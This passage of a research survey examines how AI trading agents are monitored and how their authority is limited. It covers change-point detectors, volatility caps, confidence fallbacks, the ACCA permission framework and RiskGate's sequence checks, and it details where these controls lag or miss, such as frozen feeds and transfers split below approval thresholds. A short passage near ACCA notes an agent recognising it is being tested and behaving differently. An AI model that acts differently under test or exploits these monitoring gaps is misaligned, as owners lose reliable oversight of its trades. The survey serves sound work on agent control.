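*Scale or speed?* (Lyu and Lee, 2026) compared detectors at matched false-alarm rates on simulated prices whose volatility fluctuated within each regime. The three regimes had typical annual volatilities of about 14%, 28% and 41%. At a target of one false alarm per 1,000 observations, CUSUM caught 22.8% of changes within 100 observations and a hidden Markov model caught 18.0%. The average delay for the changes they caught was about 64 observations. At two or five false alarms per 1,000, the hidden Markov model and machine-learning classifiers did better than CUSUM.

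These results are much worse than the theoretical 9 observations for a sudden doubling. In the simulation, volatility moved gradually to its new level, covering half the distance in about 44 trading days, and the detector had to estimate the old level from noisy data. A real trading agent would face both problems.

In a second test, the regimes had the same long-run volatility and differed only in how fast it fluctuated. The best method detected 12.4% of changes, and CUSUM detected 8.8%, about as many as random alarms would.

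Lyu and Lee also used daily share returns from 2005 to 2025 to forecast whether the next month's volatility would be low, medium or high. In the United States, assuming that the last month's level would continue was right 55.8% of the time, averaged over the three levels, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Their best model reached 58.9% by adding path signatures, which summarise the order and shape of recent returns. But signatures did not produce earlier alarms in the simulations. With one such classifier, they gave no clear gain in the first 25 observations after a change and helped most in established regimes. A model that forecasts volatility well can therefore still be slow to detect a change.

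### Warnings from real markets

*Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tests a detector that looks for signs of market stress before the stress becomes visible. The detector follows four signals each second, including the quantity of orders on offer and a hidden Markov model's uncertainty about the regime. It raises an alarm when the largest signal is unusually high and still rising. The test covered one week of Bitcoin trading with five stress events. In each event, the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed above three times its recent median for at least 30 seconds.

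| Detector | Average timing | Events detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-signal detector | 38 seconds before | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Hidden Markov model | 19 seconds before | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| CUSUM | 6 seconds before | 3 of 5 | 6 |
| Bayesian change-point detection | 4 seconds before | 3 of 5 | 7 |
| Order imbalance | 8 seconds after | 5 of 5 | 4 |
| Short-term volatility | 14 seconds after | 5 of 5 | 5 |

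Five events are too few to rank these methods, but a fall in the quantity on offer was the first sign in all four early detections. Orders away from the best price also declined in the 2010 flash crash. Only an automatic control can use a 38-second warning, because a language-model agent can take minutes to decide.

Hiremath and Hiremath also ran 200 simulations, in which the detector caught 3% of short, faint build-ups and 98% of long, strong ones. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, but their totals are inconsistent. The simulation settings imply about 37 stress events per run. At the reported detection rate of 54%, about 20 of these would be detected early, but they report an average of 4.5.

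Other tests on market data check whether alarms match known events. *SCAN* (2026) found changes in hourly Bitcoin prices on 40 of 3,378 days, and 33 of those days coincided with events in Reuters reports. Bitcoin news is so frequent that many random days might match too, and the comparison doesn't show how quickly the changes were detected. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) combined market data with text to detect shifts in the US government bond market. Of its 30 detections, 23 fell within 90 days of one of 26 listed events. Counting 90 days on either side of each event gives almost 13 years before subtracting overlaps, so matches are easy to get. For the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rise in December 2015, detections by the methods it compared ranged from 40 days early to 14 days late.

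### Slow drift and late outcomes

Many detectors update their reference so that a lasting change doesn't keep setting off alarms, but this can hide a slow drift. Suppose a detector compares volatility with a weighted average of its past values, with weights that halve every 50 days, one of the settings Lyu and Lee tried for CUSUM. If volatility grows by 0.2% a day, it doubles in about 16 months but is never more than about 16% above the reference.

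Conformal martingales have the same weakness if new errors join the pool used for ranking. After a shift, the pool fills with large errors, so further large errors begin to look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a method that compares every new score with a fixed set of old data and adds a penalty for the set's limited size. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the reference fixed, and calculates the exact probability of each new rank so that the limit on false alarms still holds. A fixed reference catches slow drift, but as the market evolves, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm for changes the agent handles well, and someone will have to decide whether to replace the reference.

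A changed relation between inputs and outcomes takes even longer to detect, because the evidence arrives only when trades resolve. In *Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making*, Sakurai, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) tested a system that made a decision every two weeks and judged each one over the following six months, so it made about 13 more decisions before it could learn from the first.

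Even when outcomes are known immediately, wins and losses carry little information. If an agent's share of winning trades falls from 55% to 45%, each trade supplies an average of 0.02 units of evidence. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 trades, detection takes about 344 trades, or about 16 months for an agent that trades once a day. Including the sizes of the gains and losses would speed up detection, though not for the option seller described earlier.

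### Unfamiliar markets and bad data

A detector can flag a market as new without indicating whether it is dangerous. A distribution-free martingale may react to a regime that no one has modelled, but it reacts the same way to a harmless change, such as an exchange extending its trading hours. Developers also can't measure how often a detector misses unprecedented events, because their test data contain none.

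Faulty data can hide a shift or set off a false alarm. If a price feed freezes, every return is zero and scores −0.69 in the CUSUM for doubled volatility, so the total stays at zero even if the real price is collapsing. A price of $49 recorded as $4.90, by contrast, sets off an immediate alarm. When models in Nof1's trials read prices in the wrong order, a volatility detector would have missed the error, because reversing a series doesn't change the size of its moves. Separate checks on timestamps and price order, and a comparison with a second data source, are easy ways to catch such faults.

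Hiremath and Hiremath's detector missed one event, which came just after an interruption in the data feed. The quantity on offer was already low when that session began, so there was little further decline to detect. Hiremath and Hiremath subtracted the normal level for each hour and weekday, because otherwise the detector gave false alarms at predictable times.

### Changes that come from the agent

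An agent's own orders can move the prices that its detector monitors. In the Knight Capital failure, for example, a price detector would have raised an alarm without showing that Knight's own orders were the cause. Comparing the agent's orders with total market volume would help separate price moves the agent caused from those it didn't. This is harder when many owners run similar agents, since no owner can see the others' orders.

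The agent can also change while the market stays the same, for example after retraining or when a supplier updates the model. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) simulated a trading policy that sets its position, within a fixed limit, based on trading costs and other inputs. After 300 periods, they made the policy six times as sensitive to costs, and every position still stayed within the limit.

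The simplest monitor measured how closely positions and costs moved together over the last 20 periods, and it raised an alarm 55 periods after the change. A second monitor reran the policy with different costs while holding the other inputs fixed, which removed most of the noise and cut the delay to 7 periods. Neither monitor gave a false alarm in 100 test periods, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of one per 100. The second monitor suits a policy that always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it would probably work less well on a language model whose trades vary between identical runs.

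### What happened after the alarm

Few of these tests connected a detector to an agent's authority.

| Detector | Test data | Action tested |
|---|---|---|
| Halt after a sudden price fall, in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* | Simulated market | Froze agents' new orders for ten minutes |
| Lyu and Lee's volatility forecasts | Daily share returns, 2005–2025 | Changed the size of a portfolio's investment |
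| Lyu and Lee's CUSUM and regime detectors | Simulated prices | None |
| Hiremath and Hiremath's detectors | Simulated and Bitcoin order books | None |
| Aldridge and Krawciw's policy monitors | Simulated trading | None; proposed as a trigger for review |

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose KL divergence as a trigger for restricting AI agents, but they have not yet measured how well it works. The conformal papers treat an alarm as a reason to investigate or retrain a model, and none tests it as a control on trading. In Lyu and Lee's portfolios, more accurate forecasts did not clearly improve returns relative to risk.

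An automatic response would have to work despite many false alarms. In Lyu and Lee's first simulation, changes occurred about once every 550 observations. If CUSUM caught 23% of them and gave one false alarm per 1,000 observations, only about three alarms in ten would be real. If an agent sold everything at each alarm, about seven in ten of those sales would be unnecessary. An agent that only stopped buying would miss some good trades but avoid the cost of those sales.

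## Can limits follow measured risk or the model's confidence?

An alarm forces a choice between acting and not acting, and most alarms may be false. Software can instead adjust a limit gradually by recalculating it from a running estimate of market conditions, usually volatility, or of the model's confidence in its own choice. This is the simplest kind of dynamic authority, a design in which the agent's permissions change with conditions, evidence or the agent's own behaviour.

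### A cap that shrinks as volatility rises

With a risk budget, the owner fixes the acceptable loss and lets the position vary. Rearranging the one-day value-at-risk formula gives

$$\text{maximum position} = \frac{\text{permitted loss}}{2.33 \times \text{estimated daily volatility}}$$

With a permitted loss of $233,000 and volatility of 1%, the cap is $10 million. If volatility rises to 4%, the cap falls to $2.5 million and the 99% loss stays at $233,000. Under a fixed $10 million cap, that loss would grow to $932,000.

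The formula leaves out the time needed to sell, though a smaller position also sells faster. It also omits correlation between assets, so a portfolio needs a budget based on its combined volatility instead of a separate cap for each asset.

The formula would also allow an almost unlimited position in a very quiet market. The gold futures strategy in *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) avoids this with a maximum:

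$$w = \min\left(2,\; \frac{\sigma^*}{\hat\sigma}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the position as a multiple of capital, $\sigma^*$ is a target volatility equivalent to 15% a year, and $\hat\sigma$ is the current volatility estimate. The 2 is an authority ceiling, a fixed limit on the position the owner will allow under any conditions.

Volatility scaling can keep risk close to its target over long periods. *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control* (2026) applied it to a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Scaling reduced the fund's annual volatility from 19.1% to 14.9%, against a target of 15%. A simple version and one that corrected for its past misses had the same overall volatility, but at any given time the simple version was off target by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the version with corrections.

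Language-model agents may need such a rule. The agents that Barton and colleagues followed kept their leverage constant and took larger positions in volatile markets, with a median of $5,000 in the most volatile band and $3,500 in the calmest. If leverage of 5 suited the calmest band, a risk budget would have allowed about 0.9 in the most volatile one. Barton and colleagues recommend building this scaling into the tool that places orders, but they haven't tested it. They found that widening stop-losses in the most volatile quarter of markets worsened results by about 0.7% per position. A wider stop on a position of the same size also means a larger loss when the stop triggers.

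### Late in both directions

Nobody can observe today's volatility directly, so the cap depends on past returns. A common estimate is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which mixes the previous estimate with the latest squared return:

$$\hat\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \theta\,\hat\sigma_t^2 + (1-\theta)\,r_t^2$$

With $\theta$ at 0.94, a common setting for daily data, each new return has a weight of 6%. Suppose true volatility jumps from 1% to 4%, stays there long enough for the estimate to catch up, and then drops back to 1%. If each day's squared return equals its expected value, the cap moves as follows.

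| Days since the change | Cap after volatility rises | Cap after volatility falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 1 | $7.3 million | $2.6 million |
| 5 | $4.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 10 | $3.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 20 | $2.9 million | $4.3 million |
| 40 | $2.6 million | $6.6 million |

On the first turbulent day, the agent can still hold $10 million, so its 99% loss is four times the permitted amount. The cap halves within about four days, but after calm returns it takes 26 days to climb back to $5 million. The cap recovers more slowly than it falls because the returns are squared. A 4% move counts 16 times as much as a 1% move, so a few large moves quickly dominate the average and then take weeks to fade from it.

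Even one day of extra delay can matter. *A generic nonparametric value-at-risk estimator for high dimensions* (2026) bases its estimates on the last 14 days of returns. In especially volatile months, losses exceeded the estimate 2.5% to 3.0% of the time. When the data were one day older, the rate rose to between 3.0% and 3.5%. The delay had the opposite effect when volatility fell, so the long-run rate hardly changed. An owner who checked only the long-run rate would miss the increase in volatile months.

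A shorter memory makes the cap react faster, but also makes it fluctuate even when the market hasn't changed. Designers can instead let the cap fall faster than it rises, since a late cut risks a large loss and a late increase only means missed trades. *Beyond Forecasting: Recasting Volatility Control as a Routing Problem* includes a controller that can lower exposure by up to 0.75 times capital in one step but raise it by only 0.20, so reversing a full cut takes four steps. The same controller halves its usual exposure when estimated volatility is at least 1.75 times its recent median.

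If many owners use the same formula, their caps will also fall at the same time, which can add to selling in a crisis.

### The Swiss franc in January 2015

If a market stays volatile, a lagging risk estimate will eventually reflect that volatility, but it gives no protection against a single jump unlike anything in the recent data.

In 2011, the Swiss National Bank began holding the franc at about 1.20 to the euro. By early 2015 the exchange rate hardly moved from day to day. On 15 January the bank stopped intervening, and the franc rose by about 16% in a day. Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, applied six standard risk models to the exchange rate before and after the announcement. A companion page with the same title (2015) gives daily estimates for a €1,000 portfolio.

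| Date | EWMA estimate of 99% loss | Cap for a permitted loss of €1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | €1.93 | €824,000 |
| 15 January, day of the jump | €1.59 | €1,000,000 |
| 19 January | €89.36 | €17,800 |

The cap in the last column follows from the risk-budget formula. It would have grown 21% in the nine days before the jump, because each quiet day lowered the estimate. The euro then fell 14.4%, from 1.201 to 1.028 francs. An agent holding €1 million in euros against the franc would have lost about €144,000, roughly 90 times the permitted loss. Two business days later, its cap would have been 98% smaller.

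Danielsson considers the second error as worrying as the first. The jump closed the gap between the artificial exchange rate and the market's valuation, so that gap could not cause another jump. Yet the models then forecast a higher risk of further jumps. A cap based on those forecasts would have been loosest just before the jump and tightest just after it, when the danger had passed.

Using more past data helped somewhat. Historical simulation, which takes the loss exceeded on the worst 1% of past days, gave €6.82 with a 500-day window and €14.04 with a 1,000-day window, because the longer window included the turbulence of 2011. The larger figure was still only about a tenth of the actual loss. It rose only to €14.90 after the jump, since one extreme day barely changes the worst 1% of a thousand. Extreme value theory, which models the largest moves separately, implied a plausible frequency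 of about once a century for a move of this size. However, its estimate of the 99% loss was only €13.90.

Daily rates also understate how bad the day was for anyone trading. The exchange rate fell by almost 40% within minutes, according to the trade publication Risk.net, whose article *VAR limits* concludes that no value-at-risk method would have prepared a bank for it. Banks told Risk.net that they had other lines of defence. An authority ceiling is one such defence. Set at €200,000, it would have limited the daily loss in this example to about €29,000, however calm the franc looked. The central bank's interventions were public and increasingly costly, so an owner could also have lowered the ceiling by hand. None of the six models used that information.

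### Falling back when confidence is low

The second kind of adaptive design uses the model's own confidence. One example is Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards (DOSS), by Sakurai and colleagues. Every two weeks, DOSS picks one of three objectives for a separate program that builds the portfolio: the highest return, the smallest risk of loss, or the best return relative to risk. DOSS doesn't forecast prices or choose trades itself.

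DOSS makes this choice with a simple classifier, which turns statistical summaries of recent returns, $\mathbf{x}$, into a probability for each objective $o$:

$$p(o \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_o \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\mathbf{w}_{o'} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{o'}}}$$

Before each decision, DOSS refits the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to the last 30 decision points, treating whichever objective turned out best as the correct answer. Each answer is known only after six months, so the classifier learns from at most about 18 examples, whose periods mostly overlap.

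DOSS measures confidence as the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. If the classifier gives the three objectives 55%, 25% and 20%, the gap is 0.30, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so DOSS uses the first objective. At 45%, 35% and 20%, the gap is 0.10, so DOSS falls back to the loss-averse objective. An optional counter triggers the same fallback if the objective has changed too many times recently. If the fallback itself changes the objective, that change is added to the count.

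Sakurai and colleagues tested DOSS at 61 decision points. They counted a hit when the chosen objective's result came within 0.02 of the best result among the three objectives. DOSS had a hit rate of 0.563, compared with 0.524 for always using the loss-averse objective, the best fixed choice. The difference is equivalent to two or three decisions out of 61. A simple hand-written rule reached 0.543, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that chose objectives directly, reached 0.517.

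| Threshold | Decisions using the fallback | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fallback) | 0% | 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.549 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.563 |
| 0.3 | 56% | 0.544 |
| 0.4 | 74% | 0.516 |
| Always loss-averse | 100% | 0.524 |

Without the fallback, DOSS did slightly worse than never adapting. At a threshold of 0.4, DOSS departs from the loss-averse objective only when the classifier is very confident, yet it still did worse than always using that objective. The classifier's roughly 16 most confident choices were therefore no better than the default, and the whole gain came from choices with a gap between 0.2 and 0.4. With so few decisions this could be chance, but it gives no reason to trust the classifier more as its confidence grows.

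The gain is also uncertain. Sakurai and colleagues estimate a 95% range of 0.012 to 0.071, using a method that treats the 61 points as independent, though they acknowledge that the points aren't. The test spans less than three years, or only five or six separate six-month periods, and the best threshold was chosen using the same data as the result. A selector that always picked the best objective in hindsight scored 0.615, although by the stated definition of a hit it should have scored 1. The published hit rates must therefore measure something slightly different from that definition.

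Even a reliable version of DOSS would not limit an agent's authority, because the fallback changes the portfolio program's objective but not the maximum position or the list of permitted assets. Sakurai and colleagues also propose a language model as an auditor that could accept each choice or replace it with the fallback, but they did not evaluate it.

### A conservative policy for unfamiliar markets

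*FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) connects the fallback more directly to trading. It is a reinforcement-learning system that trades crypto perpetual futures with five times leverage and makes a decision every five minutes. It trains several learners at once. Each piece of experience mainly updates the learner that already predicts it best, so different learners specialise in, for example, sharp rises or small fluctuations. Qin and colleagues then sort past data into five kinds of market by price trend and keep the most profitable learner for each.

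FineFT also trains a variational autoencoder, a relative of the autoencoder described earlier, for each of five kinds of market to measure how unusual an input is. While trading, it compares recent inputs with all five and uses the learner for the closest match. If even the closest match scores below a threshold, a conservative policy takes over. This policy opens no positions, and it closes an existing one if that trade has fallen more than 5% from its peak. This is a form of reduce-only mode, in which an agent may shrink or close positions but not open or enlarge them.

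Qin and colleagues trained FineFT on data from 2022, tuned it on early 2023, and tested it from June to December 2023 against 12 other methods. The table compares FineFT with the most profitable of those methods in each market.

| Cryptocurrency | FineFT return | FineFT largest fall | Best rival's return | Best rival's largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
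| Polkadot (DOT) | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |

FineFT had a much smaller peak-to-trough fall than the best rival in every market, but a higher return only for Bitcoin. Qin and colleagues report that RAQR, a cautious rival, had falls of only 4.7% for Polkadot and 6.1% for Ether while losing money on both, yet they write that FineFT had the lowest risk in all four markets.

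A cautious limit can keep an agent from trading much. Polkadot's threshold was the strictest of the four, and FineFT changed its position there only twice in seven months. In the Bitcoin test, the conservative policy was in control most of the time, and its share grew as the market moved further from the training data. Without retraining, such an agent may eventually stop trading altogether, which is safer than trading blindly but may make the agent of little use to its owner.

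When Qin and colleagues removed the threshold, the system did just as well at first but then lost heavily in unfamiliar conditions. All five autoencoders scored similarly poorly, so control kept switching between learners, and each switch could mean a large and costly trade.

Much of the protection also depends on the fixed stop inside the conservative policy. With a 10% stop instead of 5%, the largest fall in the Bitcoin test was 41.9%, nearly as large as the best rival's. With three learners instead of five, it was 39.1%, and with seven it was 37.5%. These differences are large, although Qin and colleagues call the system robust to these settings. They also did not repeat the tests with different random starting weights.

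### Confident and wrong

Both DOSS and FineFT switch at a threshold. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) tested scaling each position smoothly by the model's confidence instead. The study used a model that ranks up to 100 US shares linked to AI, and a second model trained to predict the size of the first one's errors. Predicted errors were largest for the shares ranked highest and lowest, which are also the ones a strategy earns its money from, so shrinking positions in proportion to predicted error cut the most valuable trades first. Reducing only the most uncertain 15% of positions, by 30% each, worked better.

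A deeper problem affects any measure of confidence computed from inputs alone. Sanderink proves a limit on how well such a measure can tell a regime in which a model works from one in which it fails:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1+\delta}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of working periods and the share of failing periods that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The distance $\delta$ between the two regimes' input distributions runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they never overlap. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, $\delta$ is 0 and no detector of this kind can beat guessing. Adding assets doesn't help, and tracking the scores over time can help only if the pattern of inputs over time has also changed.

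Sanderink checked this with image recognition, where large samples are easy to get. The score was the probability that a failing batch had a higher average predicted error than a working one, so guessing would score 0.5. It was 0.955 when the images were distorted, but exactly 0.500 when only their correct labels changed. For the share-ranking model, predicted error scored only about 0.55 at separating bad days from good ones.

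The bound applies to FineFT's autoencoders, which never use outcomes, and, between retrainings, to the probability gap in DOSS. This is why neither method would reliably have stopped the agent that bought bonds as a hedge in early 2022. To the extent that the agent's inputs resembled those of earlier years, its confidence would have been as high as before.

Outcomes are therefore necessary, though they arrive late and can still mislead. Sanderink built an index based mainly on how well the model's rankings had recently matched actual returns, with each result available only after 20 trading days. The index scored 0.721 at distinguishing good days from bad, while a rule based on the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, scored 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. Sanderink cautions that the 0.721 largely reflects the fact that good and bad spells tend to last. The earlier study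 *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) warns that such an index can miss very gradual or very brief shifts.

Sanderink's gate, which stopped trades on this evidence, blocked trading on 47% of days, and the reported accuracy implies that about half of those would have been good days. In historical simulation, the gate, volatility scaling and the reduction of uncertain positions together lowered the strategy's Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.88. The largest fall during crises shrank only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

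## Can authority lapse when the evidence behind it no longer applies?

An owner usually lets an agent trade because of evidence such as a backtest or a few months of simulated trading. That evidence covers only certain market conditions. Volatility caps and confidence thresholds are not tied to that evidence, so an agent can keep its permissions after the market has moved outside the conditions in which its owner tested it.

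In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes ACCA, a design that records the evidence for each permission and the conditions that evidence assumes. If one of those conditions fails, the permission can lapse even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Valid evidence that no longer applies

ACCA separates two properties of a test result. A result is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if present conditions match the ones it assumed. Suppose the agent trading ROAR passed a backtest on data in which daily volatility stayed below 2%. If volatility then rises to 4%, the backtest is still an accurate record, but the owner can no longer rely on it. The usable evidence at time $t$ is

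$$E_t^* = \{\, e \in E_t : e \text{ is valid at } t \text{ and applicable in } X_t \,\}$$

where $E_t$ is all the evidence on file and $X_t$ is the current state. The state covers the market, the agent's software and recent behaviour, its data feeds, and any human approvals.

The usable evidence supports a set of claims $C_t$, for example that the strategy is safe to run. A policy $P$, written for a particular owner, then converts the claims into authority:

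$$A_t = F(A_{\max}, X_t, E_t^*, C_t, P), \qquad A_t \preceq A_{\max}$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the authority ceiling, and $\preceq$ means that $A_t$ is no more permissive than the ceiling in any respect. Authority includes the permitted actions and assets, the largest order allowed, the agent's autonomy level, and whether orders go to a simulation, to paper trading (pretend orders at live prices) or to the live market. At autonomy level A1 the agent can only analyse and propose, while at A3 it can place orders itself within its limits.

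One of Shajari's examples starts from an assumption about volatility:

$$\text{volatility} < \sigma_{\max} \;\to\; \text{test result} \;\to\; \text{claim that the strategy is safe} \;\to\; \text{permission to trade live}$$

When volatility crosses $\sigma_{\max}$, the software follows the arrows to the test results that assumed lower volatility and stops counting them. It then checks whether the claim still has enough support, and applies the policy to whatever claims remain. The process can end at any step without reducing the agent's permissions. If another test covered high volatility, for instance, the claim keeps its support and the agent keeps trading. A policy can also depend directly on some facts. Once an exchange halts trading, the agent loses permission to place orders, whatever its test results.

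The paper includes a sample profile for an agent that may trade Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple shares, with orders of up to $30,000. One piece of evidence, E-17, supports claims about both the model and the strategy. It applies only when the market is labelled normal or elevated, the model is version M1, and the price data is no more than 30 seconds old. Live trading depends on nine claims, including ones about the data, the risk controls and the broker, and it stops if any of them fails. If each claim held independently on 99% of days, the agent would lose live trading about one day in twelve.

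Because E-17 names the model version, an update from the model's supplier can also end live trading. When Shajari replaced the model in a test, the agent's authority shrank as intended, though the paper doesn't give the new limits. An agent that rewrites its own memory or skills poses the same problem, since tests of the old version may not apply to the new one. The new version may well be more capable, but under ACCA it gets no extra authority until new evidence supports it.

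### Older ideas in access control

Much of this comes from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may use what. By Shajari's account, the usage control model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published in 2004 established that a system can keep rechecking permission while someone uses a resource, and withdraw it if the relevant facts change. Risk-adaptive access control made the level of risk one of those facts. Shajari, who co-wrote a usage control design for cloud computing in 2012, doesn't claim either idea as new. Earned Authority, a 2026 framework, also sets a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority. Below that ceiling, authority can shrink freely but needs evidence to expand. ACCA adds an explicit layer of evidence and claims between a changed fact and a changed permission.

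### The same agent in a new regime

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and ran controlled tests. In test S4-U, the model, prompt, tools, credentials and ceiling stay the same. The market starts in a regime covered by the evidence in E-17, and the policy allows live orders of up to $10,000, a third of the $30,000 ceiling. When the test switches to a novel regime, E-17 is still valid but no longer applies, so the claim that autonomous trading is safe loses its support and the policy cuts the agent's authority. When the test switches back, E-17 applies again and the software restores the authority automatically.

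Another test, S7, applies two policies to the same evidence, ceiling and change of regime. The cautious policy gives the same limits as in S4-U, and the other tolerates more risk.

| | Tested regime (S4-U) | Novel regime, cautious policy (S4-U and S7) | Novel regime, tolerant policy (S7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest order | $10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Live trading | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomy level | A3: places orders itself | A1: proposes only | A3: places orders itself |

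Under the cautious policy, the agent can still propose a paper order of up to $1,000, but a person has to approve it and something other than the agent has to submit it. Under the tolerant policy, the agent trades with real money in a market that its evidence doesn't cover. ACCA therefore doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable in an unfamiliar market.

The new caps also stay fixed after the switch, even if the market keeps changing. If volatility in the novel regime were four times as high, a $5,000 order would carry twice the one-day risk of a $10,000 order in the old regime. If volatility then doubled again, the cap would still be $5,000, but the order would carry four times the risk of the old one. ACCA in this form gives the owner several sets of fixed limits and a rule for choosing among them. An owner could combine it with a volatility-scaled cap, which adjusts within a regime.

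Test S9 changes only the colour theme of a dashboard. No evidence depends on the theme, so the claims and the agent's authority stay the same. Ignoring irrelevant changes is important because the prototype rejects orders that it approved before a change in authority, so an unnecessary change would make it reject good orders. The saving in computing time is negligible. In a benchmark that used a computer security configuration rather than the trading one, the software took about 1 microsecond to process an irrelevant change and 3.6 microseconds to recalculate authority.

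### Where the regime label comes from

In S4-U, the test supplies the label "novel", and the broker is simulated. The scenarios test whether the software changes permissions correctly when given the right label. They don't measure how often a real monitor would get the label right, how long it would take, or whether the cut in permissions would have avoided any losses. Shajari states that a change nobody has observed leaves the old authority in effect.

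A real version would respond late because its detector takes time to register a change. Suppose the label came from the EWMA volatility estimate described earlier, with the regime changing at 2%, and true volatility jumped from 1% to 4%. The estimate would take about four days to cross 2%, and until then the agent could keep placing $10,000 live orders. Once the market calmed down, live trading would take about 26 days to return. If the estimate hovered around 2%, the agent's authority could switch on and off from one day to the next.

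Someone must also have recorded the right assumption. If the owner of the agent that bought bonds as a hedge in 2022 had recorded only a volatility limit, a change in correlation alone would not have affected the agent's authority. If the owner had recorded the correlation too, and monitored it with the joint detector described earlier, live trading would have stopped after about 26 trading days. An ACCA assumption can refer to any fact that someone can monitor, including facts the agent never sees.

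The recorded assumption should also be one that is likely to fail before the loss occurs. Before the Swiss franc's jump in January 2015, an owner could have recorded that the agent's evidence assumed continued support from the central bank. But the announcement that ended this support also moved the price, so the agent would have lost its authority just after the loss. An assumption that the cost of the bank's interventions would stay below a set limit might have failed earlier.

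A developer could produce the result of S4-U with one hand-written rule, such as "stop live trading if the regime is novel". Shajari acknowledges this kind of alternative but has not yet compared ACCA with a well-built version of it. In principle, a developer using ACCA needs to record each assumption only once, next to the test that relies on it, and ACCA can then update every permission that depends on that test. It is unknown whether this saves work or catches more failures in practice. Shajari designed both the framework and the tests, and has applied for patents on related methods.

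Evidence can meet both of ACCA's conditions and still mislead. For example, a backtest on memorized prices can be authentic, recent and from the right regime. Shajari describes a similar gap, in which an agent recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently than it would in use. The paper suggests also checking whether evidence represents real operation, but the prototype doesn't include this check.

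### Evidence for more authority

The same mechanism can also raise an agent's authority, provided it stays within the ceiling. An agent could start with paper trading, then make small live trades in heavily traded shares, and get larger limits as its record grows. Shajari compares this to a new employee who gradually takes on more responsibility. The agent must not judge its own record, and one kind of success doesn't necessarily justify every kind of authority. For example, good paper trading can show that an agent keeps to its limits, but it can't fully show how live orders would fill or how far they would move the price. The tests cover only a cut in authority and its recovery, so gradual expansion remains a proposal.

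Evidence that an agent follows its rules can accumulate much faster than evidence that it trades well. About 300 independent orders in a row without a breach are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent breaks its rules on less than 1% of orders. An active agent could place that many in a week. Evidence of trading skill can take years to gather, given the standard error of the Sharpe ratio. An owner who raises a cap because of a clean compliance record may therefore be allowing larger trades by an agent with no proven skill.

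### RiskGate

ACCA can respond to changed conditions even if the agent behaves as before. RiskGate, which Marín and Chaudhary present in the paper that proposed KL divergence as a trigger, mainly looks for changes in the agent's behaviour. Its principle is to allow an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \ge \hat B(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)$$

where $S(x)$ is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, $\hat B(x)$ is an estimated upper bound on risk that isn't visible in the single action, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin.

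The software estimates an agent's capacity mainly from how normal the action is for that agent. Suppose an agent has made 100 requests, of which 70 checked a balance, 20 made a transfer and 10 changed account settings. The software adds one to each count so that no kind of request starts at zero, which gives a transfer a probability of 21/103, or about 20%. This method treats familiarity as a sign of competence, and the option seller from earlier in the report would exploit that, since selling options is all it normally does.

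The hidden risk has three terms:

- $U$, for uncertainty, grows when the agent's recent tool calls or transaction outcomes drift away from their usual pattern.
- $SB$, for structural bias, grows when the controls block one group of customers more often than everyone else.
- $RG$, for reality gap, covers actions that look harmless alone but not in sequence.

Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each is below the $5,000 threshold for a second approval, but together they total $24,000. A check on the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer. A similar check could stop a trading agent from building up a large position through many small orders.

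The software as described puts each action through a series of separate checks rather than adding the three terms together. Any check can block the action, and no later check can reverse a block. Adding the terms would require a way to convert them, because $U$ is in bits, $SB$ is a difference between two rates, and the reality gap is a match with a known pattern.

### An index of distance from the limits

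RiskGate also summarises the agent's overall condition in a viability index:

$$VI = 0.5\,d_{\text{drift}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{fairness}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{stability}}$$

Each $d$ is the remaining distance to a limit, as a share of that limit. It equals 1 when there is no sign of trouble, 0 at the limit and less than 0 beyond it, with a minimum of −1 in the index. The last term tracks whether the part of RiskGate that learns its alarm thresholds has become unstable. The index does not include the reality gap, so it stays at about 0.91 while the agent makes the five suspicious transfers.

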